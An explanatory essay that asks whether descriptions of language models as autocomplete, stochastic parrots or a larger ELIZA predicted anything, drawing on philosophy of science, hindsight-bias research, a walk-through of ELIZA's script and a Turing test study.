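# "Just Autocomplete" and "Stochastic Parrot": Did Deflationary Descriptions of Language Models Predict Anything?

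## What language models do and how critics describe them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are products built around such models. Since ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, journalists, linguists and computer scientists have looked for a short description of these programs. Three have lasted: autocomplete, "stochastic parrot", and a bigger version of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. People who use these phrases usually want to show that the programs' performance is less remarkable than it looks. Whether they are right depends partly on the programs' basic mechanism, which is simple.

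### How a model produces a sentence

A language model first receives the unfinished sentence "The kettle is on the" as a series of tokens, the units of text that it reads and produces. A short common word is usually one token, while rarer words are split into several. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 read "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this inconsistency goes a long way towards explaining why such models can struggle with sums on long numbers.

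Each token becomes a list of numbers, and a neural network of the kind called a transformer passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each list, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so that "on the" after "kettle" ends up with different numbers from "on the" after "cat". At the top, the network produces one score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

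pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and at T = 1 it has no effect. Suppose that at this setting "stove" gets a probability of 0.6, "table" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1, with nothing left for any other word. (A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.)

A separate step, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose the next token. The program can always take the most likely token, here "stove", or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "table" comes up three times in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "stove" to 0.78 and leaves "roof" with 0.02, while raising it to 2 gives them 0.47 and 0.19. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) warns against confusing what a model has learned with how it behaves under one such setting. For instance,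 the bland tone of many chatbots usually comes from low temperatures, cautious instructions and later training, and is not mathematically inevitable.

After drawing "stove", the program adds the word to the text and runs the entire computation again on "The kettle is on the stove". A full stop is now likely, and the word "and" is somewhat less likely. The program repeats this cycle until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. A ten-page essay takes several thousand repetitions.

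### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, not on hand-written rules. Parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random, and GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network on a very large body of text and compare its probabilities at each point with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. If the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.6 and "roof" 0.1, the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, when the text continues with "stove", and about 2.3 when it continues with "roof". An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the penalty, and the training program adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 2 model on 2 trillion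 tokens this way.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model continued the sentence with an invented political biography. That is a reasonable continuation, because in a history book a phrase like this is more often followed by details about the man than by an answer. GPT-2 is also very small by present standards, as the column acknowledges, so the experiment does not separate the effect of later training from the effect of size.

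Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also have people rank several responses to the same prompt, train a second network to predict the rankings, and adjust the model so that the second network scores its responses higher. Other rounds of post-training reward the model for correct answers. All of this changes the same parameters that pretraining set, so Lin rejects the common picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top.

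The Argument's columnist says that ChatGPT and its rivals are not "simply" next-token predictors. A reader replied beneath the column that all of them are, at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right that the output is still a probability for each possible next token. But after post-training, those probabilities also reflect which responses earned a reward. They no longer estimate how some existing body of text would continue, and in that sense the word "prediction" fits only loosely.

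### Text that becomes action

Most of the systems that now attract attention do more than answer, because developers run the model in a loop with tools. A surrounding program scans the output for requests in a set format, such as a command to open a file or search a database, carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model itself still produces only tokens. In an example from The Argument, the columnist told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that a video game had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. The system found the screenshot, read the message and changed the game's code, after which the game ran. Tools can also make a model much more accurate. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without tools scored between 0.00 and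 0.44 on the same test.

At the end of 2026, language models can build working software from a description. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that a model spent twelve hours play-testing and rebalancing one of his games, and made it fun. Models have also settled well-known open problems in mathematics, including ten that OpenAI announced together in August. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called these results "extraordinarily impressive", but did not think models were yet better than all humans at every part of mathematics.

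### Autocomplete, parrot, ELIZA

People who call a language model "autocomplete" are comparing it to the phone feature that suggests the next word. Some call it "glorified" or "spicy" autocomplete, and The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that people dismissed early models as autocomplete "on steroids". Journalists and essayists often use the comparison. Tyler Austin Harper gave the full idea in The Atlantic in June 2025, in a passage quoted by The Argument, saying that the programs write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another".

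*A.I. Isn't People*, a 2026 Today in Tabs newsletter, gives a more technical version. It points out that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working language model in 200 lines of code, and that the big companies' models differ from it only in scale and efficiency. This is a fair account of the procedure, but the 200 lines set out only how to train a model and generate text from it. They do not contain the parameter values that training on trillions of tokens produces, so two models may share all their code even if only one of them can repair a video game.

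"Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors; "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender still uses the phrase. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a November 2024 lecture in which she told students that "the only thing a large language model can learn is about form". By form she meant sequences of letters and punctuation and what tends to follow them, as opposed to their meaning. The phrase has since spread far beyond its authors. Lin notes that it originally stood for a broad critique that also covered the size of the models, the sources of their data and the harm that human-sounding text can do.

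The third comparison is with ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built to hold a conversation by applying fixed rules to what the user typed. The Construct's *LLMs or ELIZA on steroids*, a 2026 company blog post, compares ELIZA's three hundred rules with the hundreds of billions of parameters in a current model and concludes that both work on the same principle at different scales. Others call the models pattern matchers without mentioning ELIZA. The best known is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote of GPT-3 and Google's chatbot LaMDA in *Nonsense on Stilts* in June 2022, "All they do is match patterns".

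All of these are deflationary descriptions, meaning accounts of a model in plain mechanical terms, offered to show that its performance is less remarkable than it looks. The mechanical claim can be weak or strong, and people who use the slogans seldom say which they mean. The weak claim is that a model outputs probabilities for the next token, which is true of every system discussed so far. A much stronger claim is that the model works like a gigantic n-gram model, predicting the next word by counting which words followed the last few words in its data. This claim is about what happens inside a trained network, and it could be false even of a system that only predicts tokens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe and reject it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Part of their evidence is a component inside one of Anthropic's models that responds to the Golden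 Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, which is hard to explain if the model only counts word sequences.

### What people use the descriptions for

Critics sometimes use a deflationary description to argue that a model cannot do something, for example that it cannot plan a journey or prove a theorem because it is only autocomplete. Anyone can test such a claim by giving the model the task. Millière and Buckner call the step from "its operations are just statistical calculations" to "it cannot have this capacity" the "Redescription Fallacy". The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The inference holds only if there is separate evidence that a system fitting the description lacks the capacity, and such evidence may exist in particular cases.

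At other times critics mean that the model does not understand, whatever it manages to do. Marcus's remark is an example, since he went on to say that the language these systems produce does not mean anything. *Against LLM Reductionism* distinguishes this criticism from collecting a model's mistakes, which Marcus also does prolifically. A list of mistakes concerns performance. Depending on what understanding requires, the claim that a model's inner workings are shallow could be true even if the model performed flawlessly, in which case no test result will settle it.

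People also use the description after a model has done something impressive, to say that the achievement was to be expected. They may say that the training data contained thousands of similar problems, so it is no surprise that the model solved this one. This is a claim about what someone who held the description would have predicted beforehand. Good support for it would be a record of someone making that prediction, or at least an argument from the description to the result that doesn't depend on already knowing the result.

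In practice, critics mix these uses. According to The Argument, Harper's article denies that language models understand anything, and Harper has since promoted it as a reply to people who expect AI to transform employment soon. The Argument's column is a polemic, but if its report is accurate, Harper's reply is missing a step. Employers pay for work, so a lack of understanding matters to them only to the extent that it affects the work.

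Suppose somebody looks at a program that a model wrote overnight and says, "It's only autocomplete. Of course it can write code, the web is full of code, but it has no idea what the code is for, and it will never come up with anything new." The speaker is claiming that the model's success was to be expected, that the model doesn't understand the code, and that it will never produce anything new. Only the third claim could be shown to be wrong, and only if "new" has a definite meaning. If the model does come up with something new a month later, the speaker can drop that claim, say that the latest result was also to be expected, and still maintain that the model doesn't understand what it writes. The speaker can then keep saying "It's only autocomplete" as though it had been right all along.

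None of this makes the descriptions false or their users insincere. But whether the achievements of these systems should surprise anybody depends on whether the descriptions ruled anything out in advance, not on whether they are accurate. A person in 2020 who took next-token prediction to be the important fact about language models would have had reason to bet on some later results and against others if the description ruled anything out, and no reason to bet either way if it did not.

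## How to tell a prediction from an explanation after the fact

A description of a system can exclude an outcome, so that the outcome cannot happen if the description is true. It can make the outcome unlikely. Or it can be irrelevant to the outcome, which is then equally probable whether the description is true or false. One description can do all three for different outcomes. Suppose a language model really were an n-gram model that counted which words followed the last four. A name on the previous page could not affect its next word, so the description excludes reliable answers to questions about that page. It makes a correct proof of a new theorem very unlikely, because a string of locally plausible words would have to form a proof by luck. It is irrelevant to whether the model writes English or Turkish, which depends on the text the model counted.

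### The likelihood test

Statisticians write P(E | D) for the probability of an outcome E if a description D is true, and call it the likelihood of D. For two rival descriptions A and B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(B | E) / P(A | E) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | A)]

In words, the odds on B against A after the outcome equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose a model has to find and repair a fault in a large program. Description A gives success a probability of 0.05, and description B gives it 0.6. An observer assumes that one of the two is right and starts at 50% for each. If the model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.05, or 12, so the observer should now put B at about 92% and A at about 8%. If the model fails, the ratio is 0.4/0.95, and A rises to about 70%. Failure changes the observer's estimate less than success does because even B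 gave failure a 40% chance. If A had given success a probability of 0, a single success would have ruled it out.

According to a third description, C, the model is "just statistics". C is compatible with both A and B and makes neither more likely. Before the test, the observer expects success with a probability of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325, whether or not C is true. An observer who is 80% confident of C therefore remains 80% confident after a success (0.8 × 0.325/0.325) or a failure (0.8 × 0.675/0.675). A success does fit C, but it fits the denial of C equally well.

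C differs from a 50% forecast because it implies no probability, so the result can't count against it. If someone had sincerely given the model a 50% chance, a success would multiply that forecast's odds relative to A by ten and slightly lower its odds relative to B.

The arithmetic is easy once the likelihoods are known. But nobody knows what probability "autocomplete" implies for a repaired program, and someone who has already seen the repair can pick a high one. The test is therefore only as good as the reasons for choosing the number, which must not include the result.

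### What a theory forbids, and how people rescue it

In *Science*, a lecture on telling science from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled meeting a similar problem in Vienna in 1919. He was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any case. It could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers saw this as the theory's great strength.

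Einstein's theory of gravitation was different. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that during an eclipse stars near the sun should look slightly out of place. If the photographs from the 1919 eclipse had shown no such shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that agreement with the facts should count only when the facts might have gone against the theory. (The translation into likelihoods is not Popper's, who did not believe that evidence could make a theory probable.)

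Deflationary descriptions can easily succeed in the way Adler's theory did, by explaining any outcome. If a model passes a law exam, someone can say that the web is full of law exams, and if it fails a reworded question from the same exam, the same person can say that it only repeats patterns. Both remarks may be true, but if "autocomplete" would have explained either result, neither result is evidence for it.

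Popper's rule is too harsh if it means that one contrary result is enough to reject a theory. Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, pointed out that every test of a theory also relies on other theories. Prout's hypothesis, in the nineteenth century, was that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, but this refuted Prout only if their chlorine was pure, and they relied on a theory about purification to believe that it was. Natural chlorine later turned out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

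Scientists therefore have good reason to defend a theory by adding an assumption. Lakatos thought such an addition was respectable if it led to facts nobody knew before. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory required, and in 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers looked and found Neptune. Le Verrier later found that Mercury's motion didn't fit Newton's theory either, as Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* recounts, and an unseen planet again seemed to be the explanation. According to the London Review of Books' *The Planet That Wasn't There*, belief in this planet, Vulcan, was widespread from 1859 until 1915, when Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's motion without it. Proposing Vulcan was a mistake, but it was still respectable because astronomers could work out from it where to look.

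Rescuing a theory is disreputable when the rescue only accounts for what everyone already knows. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave Marxism as his example. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When it came in Russia instead, they explained why. Lakatos called a research programme "degenerating" when its theories exist only to accommodate known facts. He didn't think it dishonest to stay with such a programme and try to revive it, as long as its supporters kept its record public.

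Critics of language models most often defend a failed prediction by appealing to the training data. A critic says that no such model will solve olympiad problems, a model solves one, and the critic replies that the solution must have been in the data. This reply is reasonable at first, because it implies that the model will do much worse on problems written after developers collected the data, which anyone can check. If the model solves those problems too, the critic may answer that they must have resembled old ones in some way. Unless the critic can say how much resemblance would be too little, "in the data" now means only "solved by the model". Lakatos called this sort of move a "linguistic reinterpretation", which removes the contradiction by reducing what the theory rules out.

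### Does it matter when the claim was made?

Philosophers call fitting a theory to an already known result accommodation, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it is worth less than prediction. Curve fitting gives one reason to think it is. Given ten measurements at different times, there is always a formula with ten adjustable numbers whose curve passes exactly through every point. Douglas and Magnus explain in *State of the field* that this is a bad curve to choose, because real measurements contain errors and the curve has followed the errors along with the pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the curve will probably miss the eleventh point badly. If a curve correctly predicts new points, that shows it is not overfitted, at least not seriously.

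Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that the risk of overfitting is the whole difference between prediction and accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already in hand. They consider accommodation defective only when the method includes no protection against overfitting. The Akaike information criterion provides such protection. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the data and subtracts 1 for each adjustable number, so an extra number improves the score only if it raises the logarithm by more than 1. They argue that when a researcher has applied the criterion properly, successful prediction adds nothing further. They also give an everyday example of accommodation with nothing wrong with it, in which a woman lays a tape measure across her desk, reads off 150 centimetres and concludes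 that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

A slogan has no adjustable numbers to count, but the person applying it can make choices that work the same way. Someone applying "autocomplete" can appeal to the size of the training data, its gaps, post-training, or the model's lack of a body, and can choose among these after seeing the result. With that many options, the slogan could explain almost any record of successes and failures. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) observes that researchers in many fields assume that a model which explains well must also predict well. That assumption is especially risky with slogans. No formula penalizes them for their flexibility, so the most practical protection is to write down the claim before the result is known.

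Several philosophers have denied that timing matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that successful predictions were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes, who called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that this ground, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible. Colin Howson argued that a theory's content is fixed, so a given fact either agrees with it or does not, regardless of which came first. If somebody draws a thousand tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 400 are black, the hypothesis that about 40% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, yet the data support it very well.

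I find no flaw in the urn example, but there are cases that seem to point the other way.

 

Patrick Maher imagined two people and a series of coin tosses. The first person watches 99 tosses that follow no visible pattern, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. The second writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person about the hundredth toss, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in 10²⁹ and a hidden method is a far better explanation. Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin alternates strictly between tails and heads. The second person's advantage then almost disappears, since anybody can see the pattern. Predicting early seems to have mattered in Maher's version only as a sign of a connection between the tosses that onlookers could not see.

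John Worrall's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, fits both kinds of case. Worrall asks whether a result follows from the core of a theory or whether the theorist needed the result to settle something the core left open. For example, the planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This follows from Copernicus's claim that the Earth is a planet, which sometimes passes the others. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjust them until the motion came out right. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries before Copernicus, so he did not predict it in the ordinary sense, but it still supports his theory more than Ptolemy's.

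To test whether a description of language models predicts an outcome, someone has to derive the outcome from the stated mechanism, for example that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, by steps that don't rely on knowing the outcome. Such a derivation counts even if it is produced after the outcome is known. Making the prediction in advance is still an important safeguard, because arguments in ordinary language have gaps, and a person who knows the answer can fill them in whichever way leads to it. A correct prediction made in advance without a derivation is also some evidence, but more of the forecaster's judgement or luck than of the description's predictive power.

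### When silence becomes a fault

Most true descriptions imply nothing about most things. "A frame with two wheels" is a good description of a bicycle, even though it can't be used to predict who will win a race. Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is not a hypothesis, so it isn't a failing if the phrase implies nothing about examination scores.

The description becomes a claim about probability when somebody offers it as a reason not to be surprised. A standard measure of surprise is −ln P(E), which is also the penalty used in pretraining. In the example of the faulty program, a success carries a surprise of about 3.0 for a believer in A, 0.5 for a believer in B, and 1.1 for an undecided observer. Learning that the model is "just statistics" leaves the undecided observer's figure at 1.1. Anyone who says "it's just statistics, so of course it worked" is claiming that the description made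 success likely. That claim needs an argument, and an argument from silence is not enough. The same applies to anyone who says "it's just statistics, so of course it failed".

### Why memory is a poor guide

People could try to settle the matter by asking themselves what they would have expected. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how well people can do this. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of these four groups read a false ending.

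Fischhoff used four events and ran two of them twice with different students, for a total of six runs and 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it more probable than those who did not know the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21.3% and 38.4%. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. Those who believed that the British had won rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as more relevant than did those who believed that the British had lost.

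Some of this could be reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledged, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. To address this, he ran a second experiment in which he told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told. When another group guessed what uninformed students had said, the gap was 8.7 points. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth collected people's forecasts just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked later to recall their forecasts, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

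Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts and records two as failures. One failure was a preregistered 2025 study whose team concluded that the experiment has low replicability. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment as part of a study with 890 participants. Researchers have found hindsight bias with many other designs over fifty years, so the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for Fischhoff's particular figures.

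A ready-made causal explanation, such as "it only predicts the next word", may strengthen the bias, and Fischhoff's results give some reason to think so. Students who knew the outcome and had to guess what others had thought gave more reasons for their answers than students who did not know it, and Fischhoff suspected that people immediately work an outcome into a coherent story with everything else they know. But the experiments did not compare people who already had an explanation with people who had none, so they cannot show that an explanation adds to the bias. They also did not involve machines, although the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it, seems related.

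### Four checks

Four questions help establish how much a past claim about language models counts for or against the description behind it. Is there a dated record, which others can still read, showing that the author made the claim before the result was known? Was the predicted outcome definite enough that people who disagree about language models would agree on whether it had happened? Did the outcome follow from the mechanism in the description, or did the author merely mention the two together? If the claim failed, what did the author say about it?

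Suppose a critic wrote in 2021, "A language model will never multiply two ten-digit numbers without a calculator, because it can only repeat sequences it has stored, and hardly any of those products appear in its data." The claim has a date and names an outcome. The critic also derives it from a premise, that models only repeat stored sequences, although next-token prediction alone does not imply that premise. If a later model multiplies such numbers reliably, the critic can drop the premise and keep the rest of the view. The critic can also suggest that the developers added millions of worked products to the data, which others could check. But if the critic answers that multiplication was only ever pattern matching, they are keeping the slogan by abandoning the prediction.

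## ELIZA, a program whose description does fix what it can say

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. "It only follows rules" was an excellent basis for predicting what ELIZA could do, because Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked and printed its rules in a ten-page paper. With the paper, a patient reader can work out how ELIZA will answer a sentence and identify answers it will never give.

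### From a sentence to a reply

ELIZA consists of a program that searches and rearranges text, and a separate script that contains the words to look for and the phrases to reply with. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

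The program reads the user's sentence from left to right and checks each word against the script's list of keywords. Each keyword has a rank, which is 0 unless the script sets another. In DOCTOR, "computer" has rank 50, "everybody" has rank 2 and "I" has rank 0. The program starts with the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence. In "I know everybody laughed at me" this is "everybody", and the reply may be "Can you think of anyone in particular". If "I" had the higher rank, the reply might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you", which sounds much less like the reply of someone who is listening.

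Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns that divide the sentence into numbered pieces. In the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), each 0 stands for any number of words, so "It seems that you hate me" divides into (1) it seems that, (2) you, (3) hate and (4) me. A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts piece 3 and gives "What makes you think I hate you". It would insert "admire" or a nonsense word in the same way. Most patterns have several reassembly rules, and the program uses them all before repeating one.

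In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed in *ELIZA*, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and the program replies YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. "Well" is not a keyword, and when the program reaches a comma without having found a keyword, it deletes everything before the comma. "My" is a keyword. As the program searches, it also replaces "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here". The first pattern for "my" fails because it requires a family word, such as "mother" or "brother", and the script doesn't list "boyfriend" as one. The next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), matches any sentence that contains "your", and its third piece is whatever follows that word. The first reassembly rule for this pattern, (YOUR 3), produces the reply by putting "your" before the third piece, "boyfriend made you come here".

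Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program also builds a second sentence, using one of four special rules, and stores it. Several turns later the user types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword. The program normally responds to such input with one of four stock remarks, including "Please go on" and "I am not sure I understand you fully", but depending on a counter, it sometimes prints a stored sentence instead. Here it prints a stored question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". It would have printed the same words after any other input without a keyword, although the reply looks like a therapist connecting the bullies with the boyfriend.

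### What the script rules out

Suppose a user types "What is seven plus five". (The question mark is missing because MIT's computer system treated one as an instruction to delete the line.) The only keyword is "what", and its only pattern fits every sentence. The script provides nine replies for it, starting with "Why do you ask", and none of them is "twelve". "What is the capital of France" gets the same nine replies.

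Every word ELIZA prints comes from either its script or the user's input. The DOCTOR script does not contain "twelve", so the program cannot print it unless a user has typed it first. Under this description, the correct sum therefore has a likelihood of 0, and a single correct answer would refute the description.

A user can extend the script, though. In 2021 a researcher and an archivist found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it running again. This version has a teaching mode, which they used to add replies to "hi". A user could add the answer to seven plus five in the same way, but seven plus six would need another rule, because the program has no procedure for adding.

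Weizenbaum also described a limit that no script could remove. ELIZA discards everything the user types except the few sentences it stores, so it can't draw conclusions from what the user has said. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, the program cannot detect the conflict.

ELIZA's published description is complete enough for a reader to rebuild the program from it. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company BBN, read the paper and wrote a close copy, which soon became better known than the original. When Lane and colleagues ran the original code with the published script, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where this early version lacked a feature. But it crashed on the input "you are 999 today" because it treated the number as a location in the computer's memory. Lane and colleagues say this fault would have been very hard to find by reading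 the code. So even ELIZA's description is more useful for ruling out correct answers than for predicting every failure.

### "I could have written that"

Weizenbaum began his paper by remarking that once people understand an explanation of how a program works, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to have this effect on ELIZA. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum had set out to study how people mistake such a program for an intelligent one, and never intended ELIZA as a chatbot.

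People who read ELIZA's script have good reason to be less impressed by the program. They learn that it can't add two numbers or notice a contradiction, and they can show why.

Weizenbaum had expected anyone who saw ELIZA's rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but many people did not react as he hoped. In his 1966 paper, he already mentioned users who were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he reported two reactions that shocked him: his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program, and professional psychologists were excited about using it to give more people access to therapy (retold in Bender, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

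Weizenbaum accepted that a computer could make legal and psychiatric judgments, even if only by flipping coins in a sophisticated way. In the book's conclusion, he argued that nobody should give computers such tasks, because they demand wisdom and nobody knows how to make a computer wise. This is a moral argument, and a program that performed much better than ELIZA would not refute it.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 1995 about the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has because it uses language. The AI effect is the opposite tendency. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of artificial intelligence, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point around 1970 by defining intelligence as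 whatever machines haven't done yet.

In 1997 the science writer George Johnson suggested in The New York Times that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was starting to match the real thing. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Monin's summary of the usual reply to each new advance: "that's not real intelligence, it's just mimicry and pattern matching".

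Such a change of standard can be reasonable. AlphaGo could only play Go, so its victory was evidence that the game does not require general intelligence. Anyone who had thought otherwise learned something from it. But they should also admit that they were surprised, though hindsight bias makes the surprise easy to forget.

### The comparison reaches language models

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, and dismissed him the following month. Many commentators compared him with the people who had confided in ELIZA. Bender told the Post that machines could now generate words mindlessly, but people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them.

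In the edited transcript Lemoine had published of his conversations with LaMDA, he asked whether ELIZA had been a person. LaMDA replied that it had not, and that ELIZA was just a collection of keywords connected to phrases in a database, whereas LaMDA used language with understanding. ELIZA could not have produced this answer. If someone asks DOCTOR about a computer program, the keyword "computer" outranks everything else, and the first reply is "Do computers worry you". But LaMDA's statement that it understood language is very weak evidence that it did, because its training data contained many sentences in which people say they understand things, and a model could produce a similar sentence whether or not it was true.

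The comparison with ELIZA therefore holds for the people who read the output. Bender explains that they are so easily misled because people interpret a sentence by asking what its author meant, and they do this automatically even when there is no author. A chat window, in which the program takes turns and calls itself "I", strengthens the impression that there is one. *The Limits of Computation*, an article that looks back to Weizenbaum to understand ChatGPT, suggests that OpenAI chose this format because it lets the system take on personas. Lemoine was misled even though he worked on such systems for a living, which shows that technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect people.

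The comparison with ELIZA fails when critics use it to say what a model can do. Bender acknowledges that current chatbots get their linguistic information from training on large amounts of text rather than from a set of rules, but maintains that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". Even if this is true of both ELIZA and a large model, it doesn't explain why ELIZA can't add seven and five. A pocket calculator also manipulates symbols by their form, and it can add. ELIZA can't because its script contains no rule for adding, which anyone can check by reading the script's few pages.

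Nobody can make the same check on a large language model, because no programmer chose its parameters and researchers have worked out what some parts of the trained network do, but not the rest. People who call a language model a larger ELIZA assume that it shares ELIZA's limits, but they have no script from which to derive them.

### ELIZA as a baseline

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) tested ELIZA and several language models against people. In their version of Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific, played 1,023 rounds of the test.

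In some games the researchers told the language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. In others they also gave it a persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and writes in slang. The table shows the percentage of games in which the judge chose the program as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
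|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention, and its low score suggests that most of them were. The score is also a rough measure of how often people will accept almost anything as human. The models with a persona did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups, so the ELIZA effect alone doesn't explain their success. The persona was a set of instructions in ordinary English that made a large difference to GPT-4.5, whereas ELIZA would at best have responded to the same instructions with another stock question.

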